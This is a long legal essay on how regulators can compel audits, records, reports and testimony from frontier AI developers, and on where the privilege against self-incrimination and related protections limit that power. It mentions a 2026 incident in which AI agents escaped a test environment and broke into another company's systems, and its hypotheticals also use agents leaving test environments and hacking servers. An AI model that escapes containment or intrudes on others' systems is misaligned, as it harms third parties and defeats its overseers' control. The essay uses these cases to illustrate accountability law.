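# Compelling audits, evaluations and disclosures from frontier AI developers: regulators' powers and the privilege against self-incrimination

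## Compulsory examination and the right not to incriminate oneself

Compulsory examination is a legal power to make a person or company answer questions, produce records, admit inspectors or give access to a system, with a penalty for refusing. Governments have long used it on banks, airlines and drug makers, and are now starting to use it on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several legal protections limit this power. The best known is the privilege against self-incrimination, a person's right to refuse to supply statements that could help convict or punish them. The practical question is what each party can refuse, whether that party is the company, a current employee, a former employee or an outside evaluator whom the company let in to test its models.

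Where no law compels anything, the developer sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days, on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### What a regulator can compel

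The simplest demand is for documents that already exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists material that a developer could open to outside reviewers. It includes the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and the prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs behind those results. It also includes records of the computing used in each training run, board minutes, and the message threads in which staff escalated a concern. The list describes access that companies might grant by agreement, but a regulator with power to demand records would want much the same material. The company would have to find and copy the documents, but nobody would have to write anything new.

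A demand for written answers does require something new. A regulator might ask when staff first learned that a model had left its test environment, and who decided to let the test continue. The answers may not be in any file, so someone has to find them out, write a reply and sign it, usually with a lawyer reviewing the draft.

In oral testimony, the engineer who ran a test answers an investigator's questions from memory, sometimes under oath, and the investigator can follow up immediately. Interviews are valuable because the people who run a process know how it actually works, which can differ from how the company's policies describe it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups interviews with incident records and walkthroughs as "operational" information, and concludes that auditors who lack this information cannot test whether a company's controls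 are effective in practice.

Inspectors may also enter premises or systems. At an AI developer, the systems usually matter more than the building. The most sensitive item is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Inspectors might also want a version of the model with few safeguards, since refusals can obscure how well a model would have answered dangerous questions. A regulator with this kind of access can run its own tests and so create evidence that did not exist before. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes such powers in European law, including unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code.

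Finally, a law can require the developer to undergo an audit, perhaps every year, in which an outside party reviews whether the developer follows the law and its own safety rules. To do this properly, the auditor needs documents, answers, interviews and some access to the models, so this one duty can involve everything described above. But a private firm conducts the audit, and the regulator may see only the firm's report. The statute determines whether an employee who declines to answer the auditor faces a legal penalty.

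### The privilege against self-incrimination

The privilege grew out of opposition to English courts making people swear to answer every question truthfully before telling them the accusation. Church courts did this first, and later the royal court of Star Chamber, according to Justia's *Self-Incrimination*, a commentary on the US Constitution. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment provides that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness ..." In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial without mentioning self-incrimination, but the European Court of Human Rights treats the privilege as central to a fair procedure.

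A witness need not be on trial to claim the privilege, even though the Fifth Amendment says "in any criminal case". In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a person can also claim it in civil and administrative proceedings, including investigations. An engineer can therefore raise it with a regulator before anyone files a charge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fifth Amendment Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2026) sets out three conditions: the information must be compelled, incriminating and testimonial. It applies them to congressional inquiries, but they closely resemble those in court.

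A statement is ordinarily compelled if the law penalizes refusing to make it. An engineer who talks freely with a visiting auditor is not compelled. A witness who answers a binding order without claiming the privilege is generally not compelled either, because she had to claim it when the question was asked, and staying silent without claiming it may not be enough to invoke it.

An answer is incriminating if it could supply a link in a chain of evidence leading to a conviction, even if it is not a confession. Suppose an investigator asks an engineer whether she was logged in to a certain machine on a certain night. If an agent running on that machine broke into another company's network, her reply could connect her to a possible crime. Innocent people can also claim the privilege, because their truthful answers could supply such a link too. A judge decides whether the witness's fear of incrimination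 is reasonable, and should reject the claim only if it is perfectly clear that the answer could not incriminate.

The privilege has limits, however. A treatise chapter, *The Fifth Amendment Privilege*, notes that fear of disgrace or of losing one's job is not enough to invoke it. Under American law, neither is fear of prosecution abroad, which could matter to an engineer whose model caused harm in several countries. A witness usually has to claim the privilege question by question, since courts rarely accept a blanket refusal to answer. An engineer who has already admitted an incriminating fact cannot then withhold the details, so it is safer to consult a lawyer before answering any questions.

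The requirement that evidence be testimonial explains why the privilege covers statements more readily than things. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a communication or act is testimonial only if it explicitly or implicitly relates a factual assertion or discloses information. The police can make a suspect give blood or stand in a line-up because neither requires her to tell them anything she knows. A test log is similar because its author wrote it before the regulator asked for it, so the demand did not compel anyone to make the statements in it. Handing over a document, which American lawyers call the act of production, can still be testimonial in a small way, because the person who produces it may be admitting that it exists, that it is genuine and that she had it.

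The European Court of Human Rights reaches a similar result with different wording. According to its *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), the privilege does not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant. It does apply when the authorities force an accused person to answer questions, and it can cover answers that look harmless, since a prosecutor might later use them to attack her credibility.

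Passwords are a hard case for the distinction. In *Minteh v. France*, the applicant complained that he faced criminal penalties under French law unless he disclosed his phone's passcode. The Court rejected the complaint because the data investigators wanted existed independently of his will. Fair Trials, a campaign group that intervened in the case, had argued that a memorized passcode exists only in the mind. In Fair Trials' *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, the legal scholar Anna Pivaty objects that the Court focused on the evidence obtained at the end of the search and gave too little weight to the mental act the suspect had to perform to make it available. The objection has some force. The Dutch Supreme Court, for example, allows the police to compel a fingerprint but treats a memorized code as protected. An engineer who holds the credentials to a developer's weights or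 logs could face the same demand, and if courts follow *Minteh*, the privilege would give her little ground for refusing.

A model's own answers during a government test raise fewer difficulties, because the privilege belongs to human beings. If inspectors order an engineer to explain those answers, the engineer may be able to invoke it.

### Immunity for compelled statements

American authorities can compel a witness to give an incriminating answer, despite the privilege, if they give the witness enough protection against its later use. There are two main kinds of protection. Direct-use immunity stops prosecutors from using the compelled statement itself as evidence against the witness. Derivative-use immunity also stops them from using evidence they found by following up the statement.

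Suppose an engineer, under an order to answer, tells investigators that she switched off a network filter during a test and told a colleague so by email that night. Her answer leads the investigators to search the colleague's mailbox, where they find the email. If she has only direct-use immunity, prosecutors cannot put her answer before a jury, but they can use the email, which proves the same thing. If she also has derivative-use immunity, they cannot use the email either, unless they had a separate source for it, such as the colleague giving it to the police a week before the interview.

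The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1892, in *Counselman v. Hitchcock*, that direct-use immunity alone could not replace the privilege. Congress responded with transactional immunity, a broader protection that rules out any prosecution for the offence that the testimony concerns. In 1970 it narrowed this to direct-use and derivative-use immunity together, which the Court approved two years later in *Kastigar*. The witnesses in that case had argued that nobody could trace all the subtle ways in which a prosecutor might benefit from knowing their testimony. This worry is serious because a lead or a name can shape an investigation without leaving any record. The Court therefore put the burden on the government, which must prove that its evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony."

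The Congressional Research Service warns that compelling testimony under immunity can make a later prosecution harder, and advises committees to weigh that before they seek it. The same tension would arise after an AI incident, when a safety regulator wants a full explanation within days and a prosecutor wants evidence untainted by compelled testimony. A witness who lies under an immunity order can still be prosecuted for perjury.

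### Why the kind of penalty matters

In the United States, the government can require a person to report an incident and then impose a civil penalty for it, provided the report can't be used against them in a criminal case. In March 1975 oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek. Federal law required the operator, L. O. Ward, to report the spill or face a fine or up to a year in prison. It also barred the government from using the report, or evidence derived from it, against him in a criminal case. Ward reported the spill, and the Coast Guard imposed a civil penalty of $500, which a trial court later halved. He argued that the government had made him incriminate himself. In *United States v. Ward* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the penalty was civil and the Fifth Amendment privilege covers only self-incrimination in criminal cases.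 The Court first asked whether Congress meant the penalty to be civil. If so, the Court would treat it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that it was punitive in purpose or effect.

The case is a close analogy for laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents. An American regulator can, in principle, compel the report and base a civil fine on it. The privilege becomes relevant when the reported facts might also support a criminal charge against the individual who must supply them.

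European judges give the legislature's label less weight. They apply the three Engel criteria, named after a 1976 case about Dutch soldiers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) lists these as the offence's classification in national law, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the maximum penalty. If national law classifies the offence as criminal, the other criteria don't matter. If it doesn't, either of the other two can be enough. The Court has treated traffic fines and tax surcharges as criminal in this way, even though no one faced prison. A large "administrative" fine meant to deter AI developers might therefore trigger fair-trial rights in Europe when a similar fine in America would not. However, the Court does not always apply those rights with full strictness outside traditional criminal law.

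### Lawyer-client privilege, trade secrets and confidentiality

People often confuse the privilege against self-incrimination with lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Lawyer-client privilege is meant to encourage people to speak frankly to their lawyers, whether or not anyone has committed a crime, and a company can claim it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the tax authorities wanted notes that a drug company's lawyers had made while questioning employees about suspicious payments. The Court held that a tax summons is subject to the traditional privileges and to the separate protection for lawyers' working papers. A developer's lawyers who interview engineers after an incident can expect similar protection for their notes, but the underlying facts are not protected. An engineer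 cannot refuse to say what the agent did merely because she has already told the company's lawyer, and attaching the test logs to an email to counsel does not make them privileged.

Trade secrecy concerns the commercial value of information that competitors lack. Goyal and colleagues report that companies cite trade secrecy and privacy when they resist giving auditors access to their models. The concern about secrecy is reasonable, because outsiders can learn a good deal about a model even from ordinary queries. But a trade secret is seldom a complete reason to refuse a lawful demand, and more often affects the conditions of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, at the developer's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

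Confidentiality is broader than privilege but usually weaker. It may come from an employment contract or from the agreement under which an evaluator tested a model. It can bar a person from volunteering information to a newspaper, but it does not generally excuse her from answering a valid legal order.

### Where each party starts

In American law, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. *Can a Corporation Invoke the Fifth Amendment Right Against Self-Incrimination?*, from the law firm MoloLamken, explains that courts deny corporations the privilege because the state created them and so can require information from them. A current employee has her own privilege when investigators question her. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that she cannot use it to withhold the company's records, even if they incriminate her, because she keeps them on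 the company's behalf.

A former employee keeps the same personal privilege, and she still knows what she learned at the company. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement when she left, and she may have company papers at home, which raises the question of whether she still holds them for her old employer. The outside evaluator is usually an organization, so it too lacks the privilege. Its individual researchers have the privilege but can use it only for themselves, so a researcher who faces no criminal risk of her own cannot invoke it to protect the developer whose model she tested.

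## Company records and required reports in American law, 1886 to 2000

American businesses could once use the privilege to keep their papers from the government. In the 1880s customs officers in New York seized 35 cases of plate glass on suspicion that the importers, a partnership, had not paid duty. The government then obtained a court order for one of the partners' invoices. Under an 1874 statute, a refusal would have counted as a confession, so the partners handed over the invoice and then challenged the order. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in *Boyd v. United States* (1886), equating forcing a man to produce his private papers with forcing him to testify against himself.

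If that were still the law, an AI developer might refuse to hand over the logs of a test that went wrong. The Court abandoned that rule in two steps. From 1906 it denied the privilege to organizations, and in 1976 it stopped protecting the contents of papers that people had written voluntarily. *Compulsion "To Be a Witness" and the Resurrection of Boyd* (Nagareda, 1999) contrasts the Court's steadily shrinking protection of documents with its growing protection of spoken statements. In an investigation today, an engineer may have to hand over an email but be free to refuse to talk about it.

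### The collective-entity rule

The Court's retreat began with *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), which arose from an antitrust investigation of the tobacco trade. A federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges, subpoenaed a company officer named Hale, ordering him to testify and bring the company's papers. Hale had immunity, so the papers could not be used against him, but he tried to claim the privilege for the company. The Court rejected the claim. The Champion (2019), a magazine for defense lawyers, quotes the Court's reasoning that someone who cannot claim another person's privilege "certainly cannot set up the privilege of a corporation." The Court also said that the state creates corporations and limits their powers, and so keeps a right to inspect their books.

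Because Hale was safe from prosecution, his case did not settle whether an officer who is himself the suspect can withhold company records. Wilson, the president of another company, kept copybooks of its letters and refused to give them to a grand jury that was investigating him. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911) the Court held that the books belonged to the company and that he had them only because of his position. If he lost the job, his successor would take over the books, so he had no personal right to withhold them. In a companion case the Court found that it did not matter whether the government addressed the subpoena to the company or to the officer.

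*United States v. White* (1944) extended the rule to labor unions, after a union official refused to produce the union's records. The Court could not rely on the argument that the state creates corporations, because unions did not owe their existence to a state charter, so it asked how impersonal the organization was. Neither an organization nor the people acting for it can claim the privilege if its membership and activities are so broad that it represents the common interests of its members and not their private ones. The Court acknowledged that it also had a practical reason, because most evidence of wrongdoing by an organization is in its own files, and many laws would be unenforceable if the people in charge of those files could withhold them.

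Thirty years later, in *Bellis v. United States* (1974), the Court extended this rule to a small partnership. Bellis had been one of three partners in a law firm that had since dissolved, and he still had its financial books. The Court held that he kept them as the firm's representative and had to produce them, even though so small a firm was hardly impersonal. It found the *White* test of little help in many cases. Because the importers in *Boyd* had also been partners, the decision left little of that case's protection for business papers.

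Lawyers call the result the collective-entity rule. It makes an AI developer's legal form almost irrelevant. A nonprofit with five staff that evaluates models and a developer with thousands of employees are both collective entities. The main exception is a sole proprietor, someone who does business in her own name without forming a company.

### What producing a document admits

Meanwhile the Court was reconsidering why the privilege should protect papers at all. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), tax investigators wanted papers that accountants had prepared for several taxpayers, who had passed them on to their lawyers. The Court reasoned that nobody had forced anyone to write the papers, so their contents were not compelled testimony, even if they were incriminating. It accepted that producing papers can itself be testimony, because it can amount to admitting that they exist and who has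 them. This did not help the taxpayers, because the Court considered the papers' existence and location a "foregone conclusion", and admitting them would add little or nothing to what the government already knew.

A sole proprietor did better eight years later. The lower courts had found that by producing his business records he would admit that they existed, were genuine and were in his possession, and the Supreme Court upheld his claim to the privilege. It still refused to protect the contents. Justice O'Connor, in *United States v. Doe* (1984), spelled out that the Fifth Amendment gives no protection to the contents of private papers of any kind. (The 1988 case on testimonial acts, *Doe v. United States*, is a different one.)

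The strongest application of the privilege to the act of producing documents came in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, received a subpoena listing eleven broad categories of documents. He claimed the privilege, obtained immunity for the act of production and delivered 13,120 pages. Prosecutors used them to charge him with tax offences and fraud, arguing that they would never need to mention at trial how they had obtained the papers. The Court held that this was not enough, because Hubbell had used his own knowledge to find and sort the documents, the prosecutors could not show that they had known of them beforehand, and the charges grew out of his compelled help. It ordered the indictment dismissed.

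What the government already knows therefore decides many of these disputes. If investigators ask an individual for one email, identified by date and recipient, she tells them almost nothing by finding it. She has a stronger claim to the privilege if they demand everything she has about a model's escape from its test environment, because she must then search, judge what is relevant and so reveal what exists.

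### The compromise over company custodians

*Fisher* and *Doe* established that producing a document can be testimony, which raised the question of whether an employee could refuse to produce a company's documents even though the company could not. The appeals courts disagreed until *Braswell v. United States* (1988), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the employee by five votes to four.

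Randy Braswell ran his business in his own name from 1965 to 1980 and then incorporated it. His wife and mother were directors but had no authority over the corporation's affairs. In August 1986 a grand jury ordered him to produce the books of that corporation and of a second one he had formed to own it. If he had never incorporated, he could have tried to show, as Doe did, that producing the books would incriminate him. The majority held that he could not do so as a corporate officer. A corporation can act only through people, so when an employee hands over its records the act is the corporation's, and a privilege for the employee would in effect be a privilege for the corporation.

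Because this reasoning treats producing the records as the corporation's act, prosecutors cannot later present it at trial as the individual's own, as the government conceded. Suppose a developer's head of security delivers access logs to a grand jury and later goes on trial. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that she delivered them. They may prove that the company did, for example through the official who served the subpoena. The jury may then conclude that the logs are authentic, and may infer from her senior position that she had them or knew what was in them. The protection is therefore fairly thin, and it does not cover the contents of the logs.

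The duty to produce records does not include a duty to explain their absence. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union officer told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Court held that he could refuse because the government was asking for his own knowledge rather than the union's records. The *Braswell* majority accepted this distinction. A custodian may have to identify the records she delivers, but she can decline to say what happened to missing ones if her answer might incriminate her.

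Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent is still the best case against the majority. He agreed that the corporation had no privilege, but he argued that a person who finds and selects documents uses her own memory and judgment, even if the law calls her an agent. The subpoena had named Braswell personally, and the government's lawyer had said in court that the government often names an individual to make that person comply. The majority had forbidden prosecutors to tell the jury who had produced the records, and Kennedy could see no ground for that rule if the Fifth Amendment did not apply. He would have required the government to grant immunity for the act of production, which would have left it free to use the contents of the records against anyone, including Braswell.

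The majority replied that even limited immunity could ruin a prosecution, because of the burden of proof that *Kastigar* places on the government. *Hubbell* later showed that this concern was realistic. The majority also objected to letting the company appoint a substitute custodian, who would not know where to look if only the suspect knew where the records were. This argument is good for a firm like Braswell's but weaker for a large AI developer, where other employees can usually find the logs. Kennedy seems right about the compromise itself, because the majority derived it only from the idea of agency, which he had already shown to be strained.

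### Challenges to the rule since 1988

In 1986 Samuel Alito, then a Justice Department lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the Court had great difficulty finding a durable rationale for the collective-entity rule. Burton, Murphy and Meredith (2017) cited his doubts in support of reform in *The Arrival of Justice Gorsuch May Bring Opportunity to Reform the Collective Entity Doctrine*.

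A businessman in Arizona soon refused to produce the records of twelve entities, two of them law firms that had not paid over the employment taxes withheld from their staff. He argued that the old reasons for denying companies the privilege against self-incrimination no longer held after *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court protected corporate political speech, and *Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which it applied a religious-freedom statute to companies. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, Arizona and other western states, rejected the argument in *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2018). It doubted that either case was relevant and considered itself bound by *Braswell* in any event. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2019) responded more directly that the Supreme Court had long extended free speech to corporations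 and had for over a century refused to extend the privilege to them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the docket in Certpool's *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas*.

The same businessman relied on a question that the *Braswell* majority had left open in a footnote. The majority had not decided whether a custodian must produce records when the jury would inevitably guess who had produced them, for example because he is the company's only employee. The Ninth Circuit found no exception. It reasoned that a jury would assume the only employee knew about the records anyway, and that someone who takes the benefits of incorporation must accept its burdens. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had already ruled against two companies whose owner was their sole officer and employee (*In re Grand Jury Subpoena Issued June 18, 2009*). An independent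 evaluator who sets up a one-person company to test AI models therefore gives up a protection that she would have had under her own name.

Lower courts now apply the rule routinely. In a 2026 case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ordered a food company that had tried to claim the Fifth Amendment to comply with a subpoena. Even if the Supreme Court changed its mind, a frontier developer might benefit little, since Kennedy's dissent would have protected the individual who produces the records, not the company.

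### Written answers on a company's behalf

In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court barred companies from avoiding written questions by assigning them to an employee who could claim the privilege. The Food and Drug Administration had brought a civil case over a company's products and sent the company written questions while also considering criminal charges against its officers. A vice president answered for the company without claiming his privilege. Prosecutors later charged him and the president, and both were convicted.

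The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that the vice president could have refused to answer, but that the company could not have used his refusal to avoid answering. The company had to appoint someone who could answer without fear of self-incrimination, using whatever information it had available. The Court suggested that if nobody could safely answer, a judge might postpone the civil questions until the criminal case was over. It also warned that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

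So if a regulator asks a developer when its staff first learned that an agent had left its test environment, and the responsible engineer will not answer, the company must assign someone else to find the answer from logs, messages and other witnesses. The engineer also has reason to hesitate before volunteering for the task. The vice president in *Kordel* lost largely because he objected only after he had answered.

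### Employees who have left

*Braswell* rests on the employee being the company's agent, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whether a former employee who took company papers can refuse to produce them. In a 2025 law review note, *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine*, Raush counts three circuits in favor of the former employee (the Second, Third and Ninth) and two against (the Eleventh and D.C.).

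In 1999, the Second Circuit issued the leading decision on former employees. Three officers had resigned from a company under investigation, two of them after producing documents on its behalf. The government then subpoenaed each of them personally. Judge Walker, writing for the court, held that they could claim the act-of-production privilege because they no longer represented the company, and each would be acting for himself in handing over its papers.

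The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had taken the opposite view in 1992. A bank employee had taken documents to defend himself against a possible prosecution, and the court held that they remained corporate records wherever they were kept. It reasoned that otherwise anyone could frustrate a grand jury by resigning and taking the evidence. In *Jung Chul Park v. Cangen Corporation*, the Maryland Court of Appeals applied the same rule even to a former employee who held the documents unlawfully. The D.C. Circuit's case concerned government records held by a former cabinet secretary and his subordinates, but the court's reasoning was similar.

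Raush sides with the former employees because the Court in *Braswell* relied on agency, not on who owns the records. That is the more natural reading of the opinion. *Bellis* fits this reading less easily because Bellis's firm had already dissolved, and the Second Circuit had to explain that he still owed it duties as a partner. The practical danger is also smaller than the Eleventh Circuit feared, since investigators can use search warrants and ask the company for its own copies.

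The disagreement matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. A researcher who resigned from either company and kept a memo about an incident would have a good claim to the privilege there, but a poor one before a grand jury in Washington, D.C. Even in the Ninth Circuit, the strength of the claim depends largely on what investigators already know. In an antitrust case described by Raush, Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents interviewed a former employee at home, learned of his emails with his superiors and then demanded "all documents" on the subject. The court found the demand too broad because the agents specifically knew only about the emails.

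A lawyer's careless remark can supply that knowledge. In the Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Dated May 29, 2025* (2025), a man refused to produce draft reports from his former job. His lawyer had twice told a prosecutor, in a meeting and by telephone, that the drafts existed, and had later returned the man's file to him. The government could also prove that the drafts were genuine without his help, by asking a former colleague or comparing them with the filed version. The court found a foregone conclusion and upheld the order holding him in contempt, though its ruling does not bind later courts. Judges have been more reluctant to force lawyers to reveal such information. *Even Privilege Logs Can Be Privileged Under the Fifth Amendment* describes a Ninth Circuit decision of January 2025 on the lists that lawyers make of documents they withhold. The court held that a lawyer need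 not list the papers a client sent for legal advice until a judge has privately checked whether the Fifth Amendment protects them.

### Records that the law requires

All these cases concern documents that someone chose to write. The Federalist Society's *The Fifth Amendment's Act of Production Doctrine* notes that the privilege can still protect the contents of a document if the government compelled its creation. In 1948, however, the Supreme Court largely ruled out this protection for records that regulations require businesses to keep.

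In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had no privilege against self-incrimination for sales records that wartime price-control regulations required him to keep. The regulations required dealers to keep the kind of records they had customarily kept and to show them to inspectors. Shapiro produced his under a subpoena while claiming the privilege, and the government convicted him of making tie-in sales, in which a buyer has to take one product to get another. The price-control law gave immunity to people who had to give evidence despite the privilege, so the case depended on whether the privilege covered his records. The Court reasoned that the government may validly regulate prices and may require records that show whether traders are complying, and that such records have "public aspects" that private papers lack. It also relied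 on the fact that Shapiro could trade only under a license.

The majority quoted an argument by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore that helps explain why this might not count as compulsion. The duty to keep books applies to every trader before anyone has committed a crime. If a trader then makes an illegal sale and records it, he has chosen to create incriminating evidence.

Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that this reasoning had no obvious limit. If Congress can turn a private person's papers into public records merely by requiring him to keep them, it can remove the privilege from almost any activity it can regulate. The objection is powerful, and the majority strengthened it by listing laws with similar provisions, from shipping to atomic energy. The majority acknowledged that there must be limits but did not say where they were. Frankfurter also thought the result unfair to Shapiro,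 who produced the records after his lawyer had asked about immunity and received a noncommittal answer.

Twenty years later, the Court limited the required-records rule in two gambling cases. Federal law taxed people who took bets and made them register, although nearly every state prohibited gambling and the tax authorities passed the information to prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* and *Grosso v. United States*, both decided on January 29, 1968, the Court held that a gambler who claimed the privilege could not be punished for failing to comply. *Grosso* set out three conditions for the rule. The government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind that the person customarily keeps, and they must have public aspects that make them comparable to public documents. The gambling laws fell outside the rule largely because they were aimed at a group "inherently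 suspect of criminal activities", a phrase from an earlier case about members of the Communist Party.

In *California v. Byers* (1971) the Court considered whether that exception applied to a California law requiring drivers in accidents that damaged property to stop and leave their name and address. It upheld the law by five votes to four, without a majority for any one reason. Four justices stressed that the law applied to all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime and that a name and address reveal very little. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose vote decided the case, thought the driver did risk incriminating himself. He accepted the law because it served a noncriminal purpose, the state needed drivers to report accidents themselves and the law required so little information.

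Courts still use the required-records rule against individuals. In *In re Grand Jury Proceedings, No. 4-10* (Judge Hull, 2013), the Eleventh Circuit applied it to a man under investigation and his wife, who had refused to produce records of their foreign bank accounts. Federal law requires account holders to keep such records, and having an account abroad is not inherently criminal.

### A duty to report AI incidents

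A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it cannot invoke one against a duty to report AI safety incidents. A court need not ask whether the report meets the *Grosso* conditions, and prosecutors can use the report against the company. But the person who writes or signs the report has the privilege. A new account of what went wrong is closer to the oral testimony in *Curcio* than to an existing log, so an engineer who fears prosecution can object to writing it. Under *Kordel*, the company should then find someone else to write it.

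An individual developer would have more grounds than a company to resist disclosure. Current reporting duties fall on developers of the largest models, which in practice are companies, but a legislature could extend them to individuals. Suppose a researcher working in her own name runs an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. If the law required every developer to keep test logs, she would probably have to produce hers, because the requirement would have a regulatory purpose, developers commonly keep such logs anyway, and building AI models is lawful. Her best counterargument would be that, unlike Shapiro, she needs no license to do her work, which makes the logs less like public documents.

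The same law might also require her to notify a regulator that an incident had occurred and give her name. *Byers* supports that duty, as long as it covers accidents and malfunctions generally. A law that required reports only of break-ins would look more like the gambling laws, since everyone required to report would be admitting involvement in a possible crime.

Her strongest objection would be to giving a full account of what she did, what she knew and why she let the agent continue. That goes far beyond the name and address required in *Byers*. It is also not a customary record, and the Court in *Marchetti* objected to the gambling law partly because it demanded new information unrelated to any books the gambler kept. A legislature could avoid the problem by giving her the immunity that the oil-spill law gave in *Ward*, but that would make her harder to convict if it turned out she had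 ordered the break-in.

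## American limits on inspections and compelled disclosure, 1946 to 2026

A company cannot plead self-incrimination, but it can object to a regulator's demand on other constitutional grounds. *Hale v. Henkel*, the 1906 decision that denied corporations the privilege, also held that the Fourth Amendment protects them against unreasonable searches and seizures. The grand jury had demanded, among other things, every letter the company had received from more than a dozen other firms since its founding, and the U.S. Supreme Court found this far too broad. An AI developer could make the same objection, and could also argue that a demand takes its trade secrets or forces it to speak.

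### Demands for documents

The objection to sweeping demands became much weaker after the Second World War. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from the federal official who enforced the minimum-wage law, arguing that he first had to show that the law covered them. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that the subpoenas did not involve entering their offices and that the official was investigating to find out whether the law applied and whether anyone had broken it. He therefore did not need probable cause, the grounds for suspicion that police must show to get a search warrant.

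*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) set out the test that courts still use. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later told them to file detailed reports showing they had complied. The Court upheld the demand, reasoning that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that companies are obeying the law. Under the test, the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The salt producers had to write new reports, so the decision covers written answers as well as existing files.

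A regulator with power over AI safety would usually pass this test. It could demand a month of test logs from every frontier developer without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. A developer's best argument is often that the agency lacks authority, because Congress has not created a general AI regulator and an agency must fit its demand within an existing statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require developers to seek approval for their models.

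The other likely dispute is over how broad a demand is. AI agents produce very large logs, some containing customers' private conversations, and a demand for "all records concerning safety" could cover much of what the company holds. The regulator can fairly reply that it cannot identify specific logs it has never seen. Courts often settle such disputes by narrowing the demand, and a regulator can avoid most of them by specifying the model, the dates and the event. It also helps if the company can ask a judge to review the demand before it faces a penalty. The Supreme Court later treated this safeguard as part of what makes a subpoena reasonable.

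### Inspections and warrants

The rules are stricter when inspectors want to enter a business. Norman See was convicted in Seattle for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that inspectors need a warrant for the parts of a business that are closed to the public, unless the owner consents.

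Such a warrant is easier to get than one for a police search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had received no complaint about the business. The government argued that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise if they needed a warrant. The Court replied that they could get one beforehand without telling the owner. It also held that an inspector does not need evidence of a violation if she can show that the agency chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI, the plan might be a yearly visit to every developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing power for training.

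A regulator needs no warrant to test the version of a model that any customer can use, because *See* protects only what a business keeps from the public. The weights, the internal logs and any version without safeguards are more like the locked warehouse in *See*. An order to open them to inspectors is probably a search, even if the inspectors only connect remotely.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

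The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, where owners already expect the government to inspect them. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a stone quarry in Wisconsin. Federal law set detailed safety standards for surface mines and required at least two inspections a year. If an operator refused entry, the inspector could not force his way in and had to ask a court for an order. The Court held that these rules protected the operator well enough without a warrant.

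In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen cars, and it set three conditions for similar searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will occur and by limiting their time, place and scope. New York's law, for example, allowed inspections only during business hours and only of records, vehicles and parts.

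*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception look much narrower. The city required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. The majority noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licenses and had to follow many rules, but the majority found that running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

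A regulator could argue that frontier AI poses such a risk and quote the developers' own warnings about catastrophe. It could cite *Dewey* against the objection that AI regulation is too new. The quarry in that case had argued that only industries with a long history of regulation should qualify. The Court rejected this because the rule would require warrants for inspections in new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, however carefully Congress wrote the statute.

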